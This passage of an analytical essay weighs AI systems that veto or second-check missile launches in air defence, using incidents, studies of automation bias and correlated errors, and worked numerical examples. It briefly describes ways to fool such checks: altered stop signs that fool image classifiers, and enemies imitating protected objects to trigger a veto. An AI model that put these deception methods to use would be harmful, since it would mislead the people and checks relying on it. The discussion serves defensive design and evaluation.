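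It also has no row for cases where the machine cannot identify the target. The jets that USS Gettysburg fired on were labelled "unknown". If the machine had also classed them as unknown, a MinAI-style veto would have allowed both shots, because the machine would not have identified anything protected. To stop them, it would have needed evidence that the ship's own system had missed. Requiring the machine's concurrence would have stopped both shots without that evidence, but it would also leave a ship defenceless against an attacker that the machine could not identify.

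### From a red cross to a radar track

An airliner has no emblem that radar can read, so the software has to infer what it is from a transponder code, a flight plan and a route, any of which may be missing or wrong. A friendly fighter also differs from a hospital because the law of war does not protect it in the same way. Galliott and Scholz want their weapons to prevent attacks on friendly forces too, but most of their examples are things that a camera could recognise or a map could list.

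Their rule about unexpected objects also works badly in air defence. Before a planned strike, staff can study what is near the target and decide what to do about it, so the weapon needs to react only to what they did not foresee. A missile crew has no such planning stage for each contact. A scheduled airliner on its usual route is expected, but the veto should still protect it. An air-defence version would therefore have to treat a match with the schedule as a reason to block the launch.

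The largest change is in the consequences of a mistaken refusal. If a bomb turns away from a building that was a lawful target, the commander loses an opportunity, but the building will often still be there the next day. Devitt and colleagues record this result as "military objective not achieved". The same phrase would apply if a destroyer failed to shoot down an incoming missile, even though the ship's crew might be killed.

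A wrong block can kill people too, which weakens the claim that a forbidding machine makes only "life" decisions. A defender of the veto could reply that sailors have accepted a risk that airline passengers have not, and that deliberately firing at passengers is worse than failing to stop an attack on a warship, so the two harms need not count equally even if the number of deaths is the same. That is a reasonable case for a veto that protects airliners, but a much weaker one for a veto that protects friendly jets, whose pilots have accepted risks similar to the sailors'.

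### Deception, self-defence and the override

An enemy who knows that a weapon will not attack certain things has a reason to imitate them. Galliott and Scholz answer that the law of war already forbids this as perfidy, which means betraying an opponent's trust by feigning protected status. They admit that many fighters ignore the law, so they also offer practical defences. The Red Cross could confirm whether a marked site was its own, and wide-area surveillance could check for misuse of the emblem. If planners already knew that a marking was false, the weapon would not treat it as unexpected. Devitt and colleagues add that software should detect contradictions, such as a red cross on something shaped like a tank, and compare its sensor data with reports from other sources.

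Subtler tricks exploit weaknesses in the software itself. One research team altered stop signs so that the changes looked like ordinary wear, and an image classifier misread every one as a speed-limit sign. A second team tested a detector on the same signs, and it recognised all of them. According to Galliott and Scholz, the results differed because the first team had cropped the pictures by hand, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, as a weapon would. They found it hard to imagine a trick that worked at every angle and distance, but thought the question needed more research. They also wanted developers to publish their code and images so that others could find the flaws. Devitt and colleagues proposed protecting training data from tampering and forbidding developers to build on models trained with unverified data.

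These replies are reasonably good for a planned strike, where somebody has time to check. A ship under attack may have only seconds, and calling the Red Cross would not help it identify a radar contact. Deception is already a danger without a machine, because crews hold fire when a contact looks civilian, but an officer who suspects a trick can still fire. A strict veto would remove that option, so an enemy who had learned to trigger it could stop the ship from firing every time.

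#### When the crew is under attack

Galliott and Scholz argue that the veto is no longer needed when a target attacks the weapon, because no genuine humanitarian object would do so. They do not discuss a crew that needs the weapon to defend itself. In that case, a machine that blocked the shot would interfere with the commander's right to defend the unit.

One could extend their argument by lifting the veto whenever a contact did something no airliner or friendly jet would do. This would work for a ballistic missile, whose speed and path distinguish it from both. It would help less with a cruise missile flying at an airliner's speed, or with a friendly jet descending towards its carrier.

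An exemption could also remove the veto when the crew most needed it. In the 2003 Tornado case, the Patriot system marked the jet on the crew's screens as an anti-radiation missile, according to Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017). If anti-radiation missiles had been exempt, and the veto had taken its classification from the battery, the misclassification would have switched off the veto. The veto software would need to check whether the exemption applied without relying on the battery's classification.

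#### If the crew can switch it off

Allowing a crew to override the machine would protect the crew from a mistaken veto, but it would also let a crew convinced that an airliner is attacking override a correct one. The airliner would then be in as much danger as it was without the machine. Devitt and colleagues do not settle whether a crew should have this power. Their abstract says that human judgement can "override AI recommendations", but in their table the machine's refusal is final.

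An override doesn't necessarily restore all of the original risk, because the crew must first notice the disagreement and respond to it. Designers can also make the override harder to use. In Arkin's design, changing the permanent rules drawn from the law of war required two-key permission. Arkin also told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that a message would go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Unlike a later review, a second key takes time before launch, and someone has to decide who holds it.

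Frequent false alarms could undo any of these arrangements. Devitt describes an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its safety settings had been turned down because they were too sensitive and distracted the drivers. Commanders might well turn down the sensitivity of a veto that kept blocking good shots.

### Vetoes in service

Militaries have already used a simple veto in air defence, without AI. The Soviet army adopted the Igla-1, a shoulder-fired missile, in 1981. According to Valka.cz's *9K310 Igla-1*, its launcher included a radio interrogator that automatically blocked firing when it received a friendly reply from the direction of the target. The antenna covered a 30-degree sector, which is about 2.7 kilometres wide at the missile's maximum range of 5 kilometres. A friendly aircraft anywhere in that sector could therefore block a shot at a nearby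 enemy. The soldier could switch off the block to take the shot, but this also removed the friendly aircraft's protection.

BICC's *IGLA (SA-16 / SA-18)* lists the identification system as optional, so some buyers may have gone without it. The system also shows that a machine can usefully veto a launch just by recognising one kind of reply, without classifying the target. But it does not protect an aircraft whose reply fails to arrive, or an airliner that carries no military code.

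The AI versions are less advanced. Arkin's governor was a prototype in a simulator, and he told Hyman that the Pentagon had given him little or no feedback on whether it would use the work. Galliott and Scholz said that if a military added MinAI to an existing weapon, it would also have to carry out a new legal review, because the software would change how the weapon functions. They hoped that such reviews would eventually make the ability to recognise protected objects a recommended standard.

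The nearest product is probably Athena AI, which is linked to both companies that ran the surrender trials. Skyborne Technologies calls Athena its joint venture, and Wong's *Cyborg Dynamics Warfighter UGV development breaks cover* reports that Cyborg Dynamics has fitted the system, which it describes as a decision-support tool, to a robotic ground vehicle. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, co-founder Stephen Bornstein says Athena allows a "wave-off" if, for example, a civilian enters the strike radius, but that a human must still authorise an attack. He doesn't say whether the software can call off the attack by itself or only prompts someone to do so. Australian government scientists tested Athena with soldiers who direct air strikes, in an exercise where civilians and protected people kept changing roles. Bornstein says the soldiers' decisions were faster and more lawful with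 it, but he gives no figures.

It is unclear whether any military has put an AI veto into service. The research has partly moved towards advice. Devitt, for example, discusses software that recognises protected symbols in order to alert the operator or the chain of command. Athena's developers also work on defence against drones, and Bornstein says they take care to include correctly labelled civilian transport planes in the training data. A veto for a missile crew would need the same data and also a connection to the launcher, which he does not mention.

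## The case against adding the layer

An advisory check helps only if the crew weighs its warnings, and a veto is safe to add only if the crew still tries to identify the target correctly on its own. Critics of military AI doubt that crews will keep doing either. Most of them have in mind software that proposes ground targets for a person to approve, so some of their objections are weaker against a program that can only stop a launch.

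### When the check becomes the decision

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a hypothetical crew facing a large, slow aircraft that is sending a civilian code but seems to be on a hostile approach. The enemy has faked transponder signals before, so the code proves little. The crew has only moments to decide, and the data behind the identification is held by the system alone.

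The system could present its view in four ways. It could label an aircraft hostile and lock a weapon on to it, label the aircraft friendly and open a radio channel to warn it, offer a ranked list of options, or display only the raw data.

When the system displays "hostile" and a weapon is already locked on, the crew need only agree, but to disagree it would need evidence held in the system. "Friendly" is also a conclusion, but the crew can test it by radio, because a real airline pilot may reply or turn away. An attacker using a faked identification code would gain the seconds this takes. Showing the crew only raw data would avoid reducing its role to approving the machine's conclusion, but it would also provide no second opinion, leaving the crew where it was without the machine.

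Feldman and colleagues warn about the ranked list, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. They expect a crew to study the options the first few times, but to start picking the top one without looking at the rest if it keeps being right. They expect this to happen sooner when time is short.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that as machines took over more air-defence tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision, a role both minimal and impossibly complex. It catalogues 28 air-defence systems and looks closely at four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) adds that the person in the loop may end up "ornamental", there mainly to reassure. Civilian experiments offer similar evidence. In one with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety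 Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.

The harm done by a crew that simply copies the machine depends on which of them identifies aircraft more accurately. Suppose a crew alone would mistake 50 in 1,000 friendly aircraft for enemies, the machine would mistake 20, and their errors are independent. If a launch requires both to classify an aircraft as hostile, only 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft is in danger. If the crew copies the machine, 20 are, which loses most of the expected protection but is still better than the crew alone. Copying makes things worse than having no machine only if the machine is less accurate than the crew.

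Designers can also make copying harder by having the software withhold its identification until the crew has entered its own. In the airliner example, the crew instead reacts to an answer already on the screen. A veto works in this order anyway, because it does nothing until somebody tries to fire. But an advisory check that waited could no longer alert the crew to an attacker that everyone had overlooked. A navy would also struggle to explain why its software had withheld evidence of an airliner until the crew had identified the target.

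Feldman and colleagues prefer a system whose rankings the crew can trace back to people it knows. These people, called "mentors", would train the system during the deployment. The crew would then know whose judgement it was accepting, but would have no more time to question that judgement.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, see people "ratifying outputs" in American targeting too. They object that the software removes friction, meaning the pauses in which somebody can verify, doubt or think about the law. Their reasoning therefore counts against fast advice, but it somewhat supports a veto, because a machine that interrupts a launch restores some of that friction.

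### Agreement as permission

If the crew behaves as it did before, a machine veto cannot cause more wrong engagements. But a captain who expects the machine to stop a mistaken shot has less reason to try the radio once more before firing. For the same reason, a commander could move a whole force from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" a day earlier.

Woodcock and Dorsey, both international lawyers, argue something close to this. The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions and holds them to the standard of a reasonable commander. They warn that once fast, machine-sorted targeting is normal, people may expect a reasonable commander to take fewer precautions and may excuse more civilian deaths as accidents. They attribute this mainly to speed, though, whereas the concern about a second-opinion layer is that people will trust a safety device too much.

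A crew that expects a machine check could rationally relax its own standard somewhat. If the classifier in the earlier example answers only "friendly" or "hostile", an answer of "hostile" should multiply the crew's odds that the contact is hostile by nine. A crew at even odds would then be 90 per cent confident, and a commander who insists on 90 per cent could let it fire. This reasoning is sound if the machine's mistakes are independent of the crew's. It fails if the crew counts the machine twice, first by declaring a contact hostile without much thought because it expects a check, and then by taking the machine's agreement as support for a judgement it never really made.

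Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks in response to a safety measure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which summarises the research before testing language models for the same tendency, reports that it appears in some settings and not in others. A review that Hedlund published in 2000 tied it to whether people notice the measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. A crew backed by a machine veto would probably meet all four conditions, including the motive, since firing early protects the ship. But nearly all the research concerns injury and health, where people mostly risk their own safety, whereas a crew that fires early also risks other people's. Studies of the effect in weapons crews are hard to find and may not exist, so the idea that a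 veto would lead crews to fire early is, for now, a plausible guess.

The effect would also have to be large to leave friendly aircraft worse off. If a veto stops 80 per cent of mistaken shots, the crew would have to attempt more than five times as many. If it stops only half, they would have to attempt more than twice as many. The danger is therefore greatest when the machine is mediocre but has a good reputation.

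A navy could measure this ashore by putting crews through the same simulated watches with and without the layer and counting how often they declared a contact hostile before the machine returned its result. Until it had the findings, it could forbid commanders to use the layer as a reason to loosen the weapons control status.

### From checking to firing

Feldman and colleagues expect that if the AI works well, pressure to give it more to do will be inevitable. Unless a treaty prevents it, they think people will move first to supervising the AI and then to standing by a switch that turns it off. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes a similar expectation in the way militaries talk about decision aids. As the software improves, it should outperform people at more and more tasks, which implies that people will have less judging to do.

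A system meant only to advise can become one that fires, almost unnoticed. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project report at the Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) wrote that AI aids for missile defence would "initially" only recommend a response. Yet the report opens with a short story in which the AI fires. A junior officer on night watch in a destroyer gets an alert that a missile is heading for an aircraft carrier, and the screen asks whether to engage. He doubts the alert and telephones the captain. While they are talking, the missile crosses a preset threshold and the ship's laser destroys it just over a nautical mile from the carrier. The contact in the story really is a missile, so the carrier is saved. But a second opinion ought to produce doubt in a doubtful case, and here the officer's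 doubt did nothing except delay his answer.

Several real weapons systems have gained autonomy, though they did not start out as machine second opinions. The US Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft, and its automation grew as the Army also used it against missiles, according to Brookings. Loitering munitions are drones that can wait over an area before attacking, and crews usually have to approve their attacks. Bode cites reports that Ukraine's army uses some that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

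The closest example of a change of role is disputed. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that people wrongly regard decision aids as harmless. They examined the Israeli army's reported use of such software since October 2023 and concluded that it increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. But according to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the army confines AI to early intelligence work, and people corroborate the results and take legal advice before an attack. Even if that is right, such safeguards would help little in air defence, where nobody has time for a later stage of review.

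None of these systems began as a check on somebody else's decision to fire. Going from forbidding launches to starting them would be a bigger step, and how big depends on what the machine can recognise. The Igla-1's interrogator could never have started a launch because it recognised only a friendly reply, and software that recognises only airliners has much the same limitation. Required concurrence restrains the crew most, but it is also the easiest design to convert into one that fires without them, because it needs a machine that can positively identify a contact as hostile. A navy that owned such a machine would only have to change what the system does after making that identification.

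Militaries can scale back automation after adopting it. The Army returned Patriot to manual mode against aircraft, but only after the 2003 shoot-downs had killed several people. Engineers could also build the layer so that it can break the firing circuit but not complete it. A later refit could add the missing connection, but somebody would have to request and fund it, which is harder to do quietly than changing a setting.

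An essay in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, for example in ship self-defence against threats too fast for people to handle. If so, letting software fire may be the right choice against some missiles. A navy should then make that choice openly and test how well the software decides when to fire. A good record as an adviser would not be enough, because a mistaken launch may destroy an airliner, whereas a mistaken warning may only delay the crew by a few seconds.

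### Repairs first

If a ship's IFF is unreliable, its data link drops out and its crew is short of practice, the money and training days needed for a machine second opinion might do more good if spent on those problems. Gettysburg's watch did not know that its IFF was failing, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was without its communications suite, which was still on its way from the United States.

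Woodcock and Dorsey describe what can happen when fast software is added before the data it uses is corrected. On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people. Crootof also thought this strike probably began with bad data. Analysts reportedly knew that parts of the target database were out of date. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst says that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years, that records had gone years without review, and that senior people found this acceptable. The two lawyers think AI did not necessarily create the error, but helped turn old records into targets so fast that there was little chance to catch it. The equivalent in air defence would be a second opinion that compared today's contacts with last week's airspace orders.

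The layer would itself need much of the same upkeep. Cruz and colleagues invented three scenarios, listed how an AI aid could fail in each, and rated each failure by likelihood and impact. In one, a missile with a suspected nuclear warhead is heading for the United States, and the AI recommends a different response from the one in the crew's procedures. The team rated both this conflict and the delay while people choose between the two responses as high risks. In another, two AI systems at different levels of command disagree over whether to deal with bombers or cruise missiles first, and there is no adequate procedure for settling the disagreement. In the third, a destroyer's AI has been exposed only to harmless drone swarms and fails to recognise a hostile one. An enemy could cause this failure deliberately by sending harmless swarms first.

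Many of the remedies they propose are simple: training the crews every year, keeping the procedures current, writing the same procedures into the software, and setting time limits for a response. They think AI aids would help once these measures are in place.

The five students based their ratings on their working experience, not on measurements. The ratings are also inconsistent, since one chapter gives conflicting recommendations a critical impact and the last chapter gives conflicting guidance a minor one. The team rated user error as very likely but minor in its effects because the AI would be making the recommendations, which seems to assume that users would simply approve them. The team was also studying aids that recommend what to do, rather than a strict veto. A strict veto needs no procedure for settling a disagreement, because the launch does not happen, but somebody still has to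 decide what to do next while the contact gets closer.

Testing the layer is a further burden. In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic points out that a misidentification built into one model will recur wherever that model runs, whereas a broken IFF set affects only one ship. He wants independent teams with the power to keep a system out of service, and trials against allied and captured equipment with sensors failing and communications cut. He also wants exercises that give operators plausible but wrong advice. He answers the objection that this would take too long by saying that a friendly-fire disaster could halt operations for months.

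None of these critics estimates the cost of either course, so they don't show whether repairs would save more aircraft for the same money. Repairs also have limits. Working equipment does not help a crew that fails to look at it. Bode and Watts want stringent training but call it "not a panacea", because some of the difficulty comes from the complexity of people and machines working together.

There is a strong case, though, for doing the repairs first. Money spent on IFF, data links and airspace orders improves identification by both the crew and the machine, whereas money spent on the layer alone leaves the crew with the same bad data. The exception is a warning that IFF data is stale. It is really one of the repairs, and a navy could install it without waiting for the others.

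## Whether the machine's mistakes are independent of the crew's

A second identification prevents a mistaken launch only when it correctly identifies a contact that the crew has misidentified. How often that happens depends on the machine's accuracy and on whether it misidentifies the same contacts as the crew. Two checks that are each wrong one time in 20 will both be wrong one time in 400 if their errors are independent, but one time in 20 if they are always wrong together.

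### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A ship meets 1,000 contacts, of which 950 are harmless and 50 are hostile. The crew wrongly calls 2 per cent of the harmless contacts hostile and recognises 96 per cent of the threats. Without the machine, the crew makes 19 wrong engagements and misses two threats. The machine is less accurate, calling 5 per cent of harmless contacts hostile and recognising only 90 per cent of threats. The machine always gives an answer, so letting it veto a launch has the same effect as requiring its concurrence.

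If their errors are independent, the crew and the machine will both call a harmless contact hostile in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.02 × 0.05). Required concurrence then cuts wrong engagements from 19 to 0.95, even though the machine is less accurate than the crew. But the ship can fire at a threat only if both recognise it, which they do 86.4 per cent of the time, so missed threats rise from 2 to 6.8. If either could trigger a launch, the ship would miss only 0.2 threats but make about 66 wrong engagements. None of the three kinds of check allows that, though a crew that fired whenever an advisory check displayed "hostile" would produce a similar result.

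When errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong about the same harmless contact is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If ρ is zero, only the product p₁p₂ remains. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) measures the overlap more simply, as the rate of joint errors minus that product, and does so separately for each true class. A navy should separate the classes too, because overlapping false alarms and overlapping missed threats have opposite effects on the value of a veto.

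Suppose the machine repeats 60 per cent of the crew's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same IFF receiver. Both then misidentify 1.2 per cent of harmless contacts, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.36. Requiring both to agree before firing now leaves 11.4 wrong engagements instead of 0.95, although the machine is as accurate as before. With these error rates, 0.36 is more than half the maximum possible ρ of about 0.62, which would occur if the machine repeated every false alarm the crew made.

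| Arrangement | Wrong engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 19 | 2 |
| Required concurrence, independent errors | 0.95 | 6.8 |
| Required concurrence, machine repeats 60% of the crew's false alarms | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| Same machine, but the crew heeds only half of its objections | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Either may trigger a launch, independent errors | About 66 | 0.2 |

Required concurrence avoids about 3.8 wrong engagements for each extra missed threat if the errors are independent, and about 1.6 with the overlap. If a missed threat is twice as bad as a wrong engagement, requiring concurrence is worthwhile only in the independent case. For the commander who rates the loss of a ship as ten times as bad as the loss of a friendly jet, it isn't worthwhile in either case, unless something else is likely to stop the missile. If the aircraft at risk are airliners with as many people aboard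 as the ship, it is worthwhile in both cases. If only 10 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile, the ratios would rise to about 20 and 8.

Under required concurrence, overlap between the machine's and the crew's missed threats reduces the total number missed. If the machine's five misses include the two threats that the crew misses, the total is 5 instead of the 6.8 expected if the misses were independent. The best machine for a veto would therefore repeat none of the crew's false alarms and miss only threats that the crew also misses. An advisory check meant to catch overlooked attackers needs to recognise the threats that the crew misses, so a navy might want different software for the two jobs.

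The figures so far assume that every objection from the machine stops the launch. Suppose instead that the machine only advises, and the crew heeds half of its objections, right and wrong alike. This halves both the wrong engagements avoided and the additional threats missed. In the overlapping case, the ship avoids 3.8 wrong engagements and misses 2.4 more threats, so the ratio is still about 1.6. Leaving the decision with people improves the ratio only if they heed the right objections more often than the wrong ones. If they heeded three-quarters of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones, they would avoid 5.7 wrong engagements and miss 1.2 more threats, a ratio of nearly 5.

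Overlap also means the machine's agreement should raise the crew's confidence less. When this crew calls a contact hostile, it is right 72 per cent of the time. If the machine agrees and the errors are independent, the figure rises to 98 per cent. With the overlap, it rises only to 79 per cent, so a crew that assumed independence would be far too confident.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this mistake of treating shared evidence as separate "correlation neglect". In their mathematical model, it can make people decide worse with an informative machine than without one. When the person's and the machine's evidence overlaps little, the machine still helps. At intermediate levels of overlap, a sufficiently capable machine helps but a weaker one does harm. When the overlap is high, one of the two, the person or the machine, would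 decide better alone than the person would with the machine's help. The model assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, though training might teach them to.

### Why the errors coincide

The machine and the crew can make the same mistake, most directly because they share an input, such as an IFF receiver that misses a friendly jet's reply. Such faults have contributed to real shoot-downs. In air strikes on the ground, an infrared sensor can fail to show the pilot a hospital's coloured marking, as Devitt and colleagues note. Software analysing the same image would miss the marking too.

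Shared errors can also arise later, when the combat system turns sensor readings into tracks. If it attaches one aircraft's label to another, a program that starts from the track file inherits the mistake. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) documents a civilian case in software for a satellite catalogue. The software had two routes for checking results, but both imported the same constants defining what the status codes meant. Somebody had inferred those meanings from the data and got some wrong, and comparing the two routes could not expose the errors. Someone found them by going over the data again, because the results "felt thin", and reading the original documentation.

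Even separate inputs and separate programs do not guarantee independence, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an experiment, published in 1986, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that if some inputs are harder than others, programs with different designs will tend to fail on the same ones. A friendly jet that sends no IFF reply, has left its assigned corridor and is descending towards the fleet would be hard to identify by almost any method.

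People who build or train the checks can increase the overlap between the machine's mistakes and the crew's. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. A machine trained on people's identifications may also learn their mistakes. Rare events, such as a damaged airliner off its route, may hardly appear in the training data, and few crews will have met one either.

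An enemy can deliberately cause correlated errors by deceiving a sensor that the crew and the machine share. If the machine also has a different kind of sensor, the enemy has to deceive that one too. If the enemy fails, the machine's identification may differ from the crew's.

Correlated checks can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites later work which found that using several versions of a program may improve reliability even if the versions are not independent. In the worked example, wrong engagements fall from 19 to 11.4 even with the overlap. It would be dangerous to buy the machine, or loosen the rules for firing, on the assumption that wrong engagements will fall to one.

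### Two kinds of sensor in nuclear warning

The American nuclear warning system is a long-standing precedent for using checks designed to fail in different ways. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, call this practice "dual phenomenology", meaning detection by two different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars then track the missile itself. Other heat sources in the atmosphere or on the Earth's surface can resemble a launch, but they are unlikely to produce a matching radar track.

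The cross-check was necessary because the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about what the sensors had picked up or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. A single radar could be wrong too. In October 1979, one detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch with a predicted impact.

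On 9 November 1979, simulated data got into the live computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, and screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, because of where the warning appeared, it did not look like a local glitch. But NORAD sent its results to three other command posts, so screens in different places could all repeat one mistake. Officials took three minutes to recognise and correct the error, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

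The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers. Its display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages caused the alarm. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the displayed total going from two missiles to none and then to 200.

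Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes staff at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The posts also received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, and those data showed no missiles. The numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were receiving reports of different attacks. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it caused another alarm.

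Both the simulated data and the bad chip corrupted the warning after the sensors had taken their readings. Another program analysing NORAD's output would have repeated the error, whereas the direct sensor data exposed it. Until then, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare the direct data with NORAD's version first. NORAD also stopped sending test messages that looked like attack warnings, and installed a display of its transmissions, which its own staff had previously been unable to see.

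A false alarm can pass its checks when they do not supply different evidence. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the report passed the prescribed checks. According to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, the regulations required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to pass the warning on. He decided it was probably false, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles. That expectation did not depend on the satellite, so it could catch the satellite's mistake. It would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles.

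A ship could follow the American practice by comparing its radar picture with a camera image or with radio signals from the contact. A second program that reads the same radar track would not meet that standard, however different its code. Time is the harder problem, because a destroyer captain may have only seconds, whereas an intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive and the radar confirmation came several minutes after the satellite warning. Cloud may also hide the contact from the camera.

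Nuclear commanders partly avoided this problem by taking reversible steps while they waited for confirmation. For example, they could start the bombers' engines without committing anyone to an attack. A missile crew could likewise assign a weapon and prepare the shot on radar evidence alone, then require a different kind of evidence before launching if any arrived in time. The rule would still need to specify what the crew should do if none did.

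### How similar the mistakes of people and AI are

Published comparisons of crews and AI identifying the same radar tracks are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from civilian tasks. In those tasks, AI models generally make some of the same mistakes as people, but share a good deal more of their mistakes with other AI models.

In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef asked 136 people and four AI models to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. The correlation between people being right and any one model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, just below the ρ in the worked example. Between pairs of models, it was 0.66 to 0.84. On 18.8 per cent of the images, people were right and most of the models were wrong. On 10.4 per cent, the models were right and most people were wrong, and on another 15.2 per cent both groups were wrong.

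All four models missed the same 38.8 per cent of the fakes, whereas Tan and colleagues would have expected 9.9 per cent if the models' errors were independent. Hard cases explain much of the difference, because the models on average caught about 98 per cent of the fakes from one image generator but only 6 per cent of those from another. Given the detection rates for each generator, all four models would still have missed about 29 per cent of the fakes even if their errors on each generator's images were independent.

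Other comparisons of AI models point the same way:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance.
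- *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult medical cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of them picked the same wrong option. The test concentrates on cases that defeat AI, so it probably overstates the overlap in ordinary use.

Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. But more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared errors can still fall.

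This matters for air defence because software already supplies part of the crew's identification. If that software comes to rely on AI, a machine second opinion will partly be one AI model checking another, and buying the second model from a different company may not make its mistakes independent. But most of these results concern general-purpose language models, and a small model trained on radar measurements might make quite different mistakes.

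The overlap between human and AI errors varies widely with the task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and AI on one set of forecasts, but only 0.22 on predictions of social science experiment results. In image recognition, *LAION-C* (2025) reports scores of 0.15 to 0.45 for agreement between people and AI about which images are hard, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

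*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and vision models on distorted pictures. People's errors matched other people's more closely than they matched the models'. That is some reason to prefer a machine to a second sailor looking at the same screen, if the two are equally accurate. But some mildly distorted pictures contained "false leads" that drew people and models to the same wrong answer. Misleading wording can also do this. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a simple problem led both people and language models to make mistakes.

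### Keeping the errors apart

Telling a model to think differently is an unreliable remedy. Byun and Wilder tried several such instructions, including one to reason as a contrarian. The contrarian instruction reduced the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 on the first set of forecasts and turned it negative on the social science predictions, but no other instruction did so on either set. The nuclear alarms suggest that different evidence is a more promising source of independence.

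The machine should also reach its answer without access to the crew's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed cases with help from AI. When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answer along with the case and was told to analyse the case independently before considering that answer. It often failed to do so. Amoei and colleagues report that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first. Its help still raised the doctors' average score from 75 to 82 per cent. On a ship, engineers could keep the crew's label out of the program's input, so that the program's independence did not depend on an instruction.

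A navy can test whether these measures have worked. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit for hospitals in which doctors and the AI judge the same cases separately. The auditors then count the cases where both were right, only the doctor was wrong, only the AI was wrong, or both were wrong. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the AI in 7.5 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but the auditors find 1.5 per cent, about twice as many, which corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.1.

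Showing that errors are close to independent takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. They also want the result to be statistically clear. At the error rates in their example, an independent pair would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. The crew and machine in the worked example make fewer errors, so a navy would need about 140,000 harmless contacts to expect as many shared errors as in the 20,000-case audit. Crews cannot work through that many recorded tracks, although software can.

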